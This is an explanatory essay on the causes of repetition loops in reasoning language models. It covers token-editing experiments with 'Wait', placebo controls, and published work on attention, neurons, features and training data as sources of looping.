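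"Wait" isn't enough by itself to cause a loop, because 120 of the unedited traces contained it at the target position and didn't loop. The last experiment on the invented data tests whether another "Wait" would make these 120 loop. The experimenter cuts each trace before a later sentence, inserts "Wait" as the next word and lets the model continue. As a placebo, they insert "Now" instead.

Inserting "Wait" starts 12 loops, a rate of 10%, and inserting the placebo, "Now", starts 10. Without the placebo, all 12 loops would seem to be due to "Wait", because none of these traces loops when nothing is inserted. The difference between the two words is only 2 loops, or 1.7 percentage points. If 5 of the traces loop after both insertions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 7 points. The data are consistent with no effect specific to "Wait" or with a modest one.

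This is compatible with the replacement experiment, where "Wait" was sufficient for a loop in 56 of the 170 contexts that didn't loop with "So". Those 56 were contexts where the model had originally looped. Together, the two results suggest that "Wait" helps to cause loops where the model is already prone to them, perhaps because it is stuck, and rarely starts them elsewhere. The insertion test may slightly understate the word's effect, though. The 120 traces had already continued past one "Wait" without looping, so they may be unusually resistant to another. Traces with no "Wait" nearby would be a better test of whether the word can start loops.

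### What each pattern supports

The table below shows the conclusions that different combinations of results would support. "No change" means a narrow interval around zero. "Fewer" and "more" compare the edited text with the unedited text.

| Removing the token | Replacing it | Inserting it | Placebo edits | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer loops | Fewer loops | More loops | Little change | The token contributes to loops and can start them in the contexts tested |
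| Fewer loops | Fewer loops | About as many new loops as the placebo | Smaller drop than replacing the token | The token contributes in contexts already prone to loops, as in the invented data |
| Fewer loops | Fewer loops | More loops | Changes just as large | Disturbing the text affects looping, with no sign of an effect specific to the token |
| Fewer loops | Fewer with "So", no change with "Hmm" | More loops with "Wait" or "Hmm" | Little change | Expressing doubt matters more than the exact word |
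| No change | Fewer loops | No change | Little change | The substitute prevents loops, or the token acts through the text written after it |
| No change | No change | More loops | Little change | The token can start loops, but something else may do the same work in the original texts |
| No change | No change | No change | Little change | The token has little effect by itself in these contexts |
| More loops | More loops | Fewer loops | Little change | The token helps to prevent loops |

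When removing "Wait" has no effect but replacing it does, where the experimenter cut off the trace can help explain why. If they removed "Wait" from a trace that still contained the reasoning after it, but replaced "Wait" at the end of a shorter trace, then only the replacement let the model write different reasoning. A fair comparison requires making both edits in the longer trace.

### Similar loops with different causes

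A repetition rate combines loops that may have little in common. In the trace about pairs of letters, OpenThinker-3 1.5B kept restating an easy fact instead of taking a harder step towards the answer. Pipis and colleagues also describe a different failure in the same model. Asked to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once, the model made progress, but it made a mistake about the sum of the digits and reached a contradiction. It then started again and repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times.

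"Wait" might have different effects in the two traces. In the first, it could delay the harder step by sending the model back to something already established. In the second, it could flag a real contradiction, and replacing it with "So" might stop the loop only because the model settles on a wrong answer. If replacing "Wait" stops 80% of loops of one kind and none of the other, an average of 40% is inaccurate for both kinds. The experimenter can sort the original loops by kind before editing them and report results for each kind separately.

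Repeated text that looks the same can depend on different parts of a model. When Pythia-1.4B starts to repeat itself after ordinary text, many attention heads each contribute a little. When the prompt already contains repeated examples, a few specialised heads account for much more of the repetition. The two cases become more alike as the copies accumulate, so a test that starts late in a loop could miss a difference in how the loops began. When the repetition follows ordinary text, the heads also attend disproportionately to words that carry little information, possibly as a fallback when the model finds nothing useful in the context. Strong attention to "Wait" could be part of the same fallback.

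Speech recognition provides a clearer contrast. The model Whisper has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript. The decoder uses cross-attention to read the encoder's output and self-attention to read the text it has already written. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself. They replaced the output of one part of the decoder at a time with that part's output for a clean recording that caused no repetition. They also tried setting each part's output to zero.

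In Whisper, replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and doing so in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Changing the self-attention or feed-forward layers had no measurable effect, so these loops seem to depend on how the decoder reads the audio. The language models discussed here have no separate audio encoder and copy earlier text with self-attention heads. This suggests that a cause found for one kind of repetition may not apply to another, even when the outputs look equally repetitive.

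The result doesn't completely rule out self-attention as a cause, though. Glazer and colleagues describe changes to one layer at a time, so several self-attention layers could have been redundant, like the two "Wait"s. Their results suggest some overlap within cross-attention. Changing one head in layer 18 suppressed repetition by 78.1%, but the layer added only 13 percentage points to what layer 23 had already resolved. If both figures count cases, most of the loops would have stopped after a change to either layer.

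### The same tokens in different models

The effect of "Wait" also depends on the model. Given the same trace about letter pairs to continue, the small OpenThinker model always looped, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, never did.

To find the reason, Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each model. They gave GPT-5 a list of ideas that would help solve the problem, such as that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L if the last word is to contain G. GPT-5 then judged whether each continuation contained at least one of these ideas.

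| Temperature | OpenThinker-3 1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The teacher was far more likely to find a way forward, which probably explains why it didn't loop. The comparison covers only one trace and relies on GPT-5's judgement, but the differences are too large to be sampling noise. On the full set of problems, the small model also looped much more often than its teacher (30% against 4%), which fits the same explanation. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the looping rate under greedy decoding fell from 76% with 1.5 billion parameters to 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion.

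A claim about "Wait" therefore has to name the model as well as the prompts and the decoding rule.

### Errors in learning

Pipis and colleagues argue that loops come largely from errors in what a model learned, because a perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does. They describe one way this could happen. Suppose that in each situation the training data contain an easy step with probability *p* and a hard but useful step with probability 1 − *p*. The right hard step depends on the situation, and the student can't tell which of *n* hard steps is right. The best it can do is to predict

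easy step: *p*; each hard step: (1 − *p*) / *n*.

If *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 5, each hard step gets a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, which is less than the easy step's 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step, although the training data contain the right hard step 70% of the time. If the easy step is to go back and restate something, the model returns to a similar situation and picks the easy step again.

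In one test, small models were trained to find a path through a network of points. Five branches led from a central point, and only one reached the goal. In the training examples, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often moved back and forth between the start and the central point. It reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, which made the right branch easier to learn, this looping almost disappeared.

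A second experiment produced loops without any hard step. Each training example followed a random branch, returned to the start if it was wrong, and tried again. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the five branches, but small errors favoured the same branches on each visit. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most frequent branch an average of 11.84 times and reached the goal in 44% of cases. When the training examples slightly favoured untried branches, the model never repeated a branch and always reached the goal.

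These experiments show that learning errors can cause loops, but Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the task is much simpler than real reasoning. In a real trace, even listing the possible next steps is hard. Their account is still compatible with a finding that "Wait" causes repetition. The model may usually begin the easy step of revisiting earlier reasoning with that word. Replacing it could stop a loop by making that step less likely, but the model still wouldn't have learned how to solve the problem.

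### Training data

Another explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. The evidence for this is strong in GPT-2, which became much less repetitive when researchers hid repeated words during training. The same researchers also trained GPT-2 on portions of five data sets sorted by how repetitive they were. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports that they found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the output. Pipis and colleagues found that even a very small amount of repetitive training text can matter. In their path task, when one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of continuing a loop climbed towards 1 as the loop went on.

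But the training data don't fully determine how often a model repeats itself. Vera Zúñiga compared models trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took its most probable next token, giving it only the latest two tokens as input. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended with one token repeating forever, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size.

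The same token also led to a loop in one model but not in another. Line breaks were the most common endpoint for both Pythia-160M (43% of starts) and RWKV-4-169M (47%), which was also trained on The Pile. Pythia then kept producing line breaks, while RWKV always moved on to something else. It is unclear what explains this difference, because the models also differ in their tokenizers and training procedures. The result may not apply to normal use, since Vera Zúñiga reports that putting just nine tokens of text in front can change the share of starts that end this way across most of its range.

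He also tested the older theory that "high-inflow" words, which many other words are likely to lead to, cause repetition. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, the most common endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one of 13 models. It was among the top 10% of all tokens by inflow in 12 of the models, but common words naturally have high inflow. It is also easy to overlook the effect of frequency with "Wait", which will often appear before loops simply because reasoning models write it so often.

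More training can also remove loops without any change to the prompt. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 20,000 pairs of better and worse continuations. On 400 new prompts, the number of looping outputs fell from 181 to 0, as counted by one detection rule. But 113 of those 181 cases still ran to the length limit after training, so many of them may have failed in some other way. The same method made no net difference to a Gemma model, for which it had produced only 2,080 pairs.

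Training and a single input token can both help explain the same loop. Training can explain why a model tends to loop at all, while the token test measures whether one token makes a difference to the trained model in a given context.

### Looking inside the model

If replacing "Wait" stops a loop, the word might have acted through attention heads that copy text, through neurons that respond to doubt, or through many parts of the model at once. As with the repeated names, changing the text doesn't show which of these happened, so the next step is to change the model's internals.

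Lazaridis and colleagues show that this step has promise but can easily mislead. They studied loops in Gemma 4 models that were asked to write long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. The researchers estimated how much each neuron in selected layers contributed to the repeated token, changed the most promising neurons, and generated complete outputs to see whether the loops stopped.

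Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to choose that neuron. But on 96 new outputs, the number of loops fell only from 6 to 4. The change stopped five loops and started three, and a net drop of two could easily be chance. It also reduced the number of outputs that ended naturally from 90 to 81. Without the new outputs, the neuron would have looked like the cause of the loops.

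When Lazaridis and colleagues instead switched off the three neurons in one layer that seemed to promote looping most, 4 of the original 13 loops remained, so here too other neurons could apparently keep the repetition going. The successful edits were in layers 10 and 12, even though removing parts of layers 13 to 15 had the largest effect on the probability of the next repeated token.

Across four Gemma models, the final edits reduced the number of loops in 384 new outputs from 46 to 12. Lazaridis and colleagues also made five random edits of the same kind and size in each model as placebos. In one of the smaller models, the chosen edit reduced loops from 18 to 2, a larger reduction than any of the placebos produced. In another, the chosen edit's result was within the range of the placebos. The evidence that the specific neurons matter is therefore good in some models and weak in others.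 The researchers don't claim to have found one mechanism behind all loops, partly because their neuron rankings changed so much from one loop to another. In the model where the edit worked best, the top 100 neurons for two loops on the same prompt overlapped by only about 10% on average.

Stopping the verbatim loop didn't always solve the underlying problem. With a longer output limit, the two largest models often kept correcting themselves in new words about a fact they couldn't recall. A test of "Wait" that counts only verbatim loops would record such an output as a success, so it helps to also report how many outputs finish and how many are correct.

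Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, studied features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that a second network learns to detect, and it is often easier to interpret than a single neuron. The researchers strengthened features in three models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and labelled those that made the text repetitive as "repetition features". Because they selected the features for this effect, the better evidence is that switching them off reduced repetition. But the researchers chose which layers to search using prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack", where the repetition has already begun, so the features may have more to do with continuing a loop than with starting one.

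Features, neurons and attention heads may also be different views of the same process. Hiraoka and Inui found that the repetition neurons in Gemma-2B were most common in two groups of layers where induction heads were also common. They suggest some neurons respond to repetition that the heads have detected. This is plausible, but finding both in the same layers doesn't show that one affects the other.

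An experimenter could combine the two kinds of test to connect a part of the model with "Wait" in particular. They would run the "Wait" and "So" versions of a trace, then rerun the "Wait" version with one part's activity copied from the "So" version. If this stopped about as many loops as changing the word, and copying the activity of other parts didn't, that part would probably account for much of the word's effect. If it stopped no loops, the effect might still pass through several parts that can replace each other, so the experimenter would have to copy the activity of those parts together, just as they had to change both "Wait"s.
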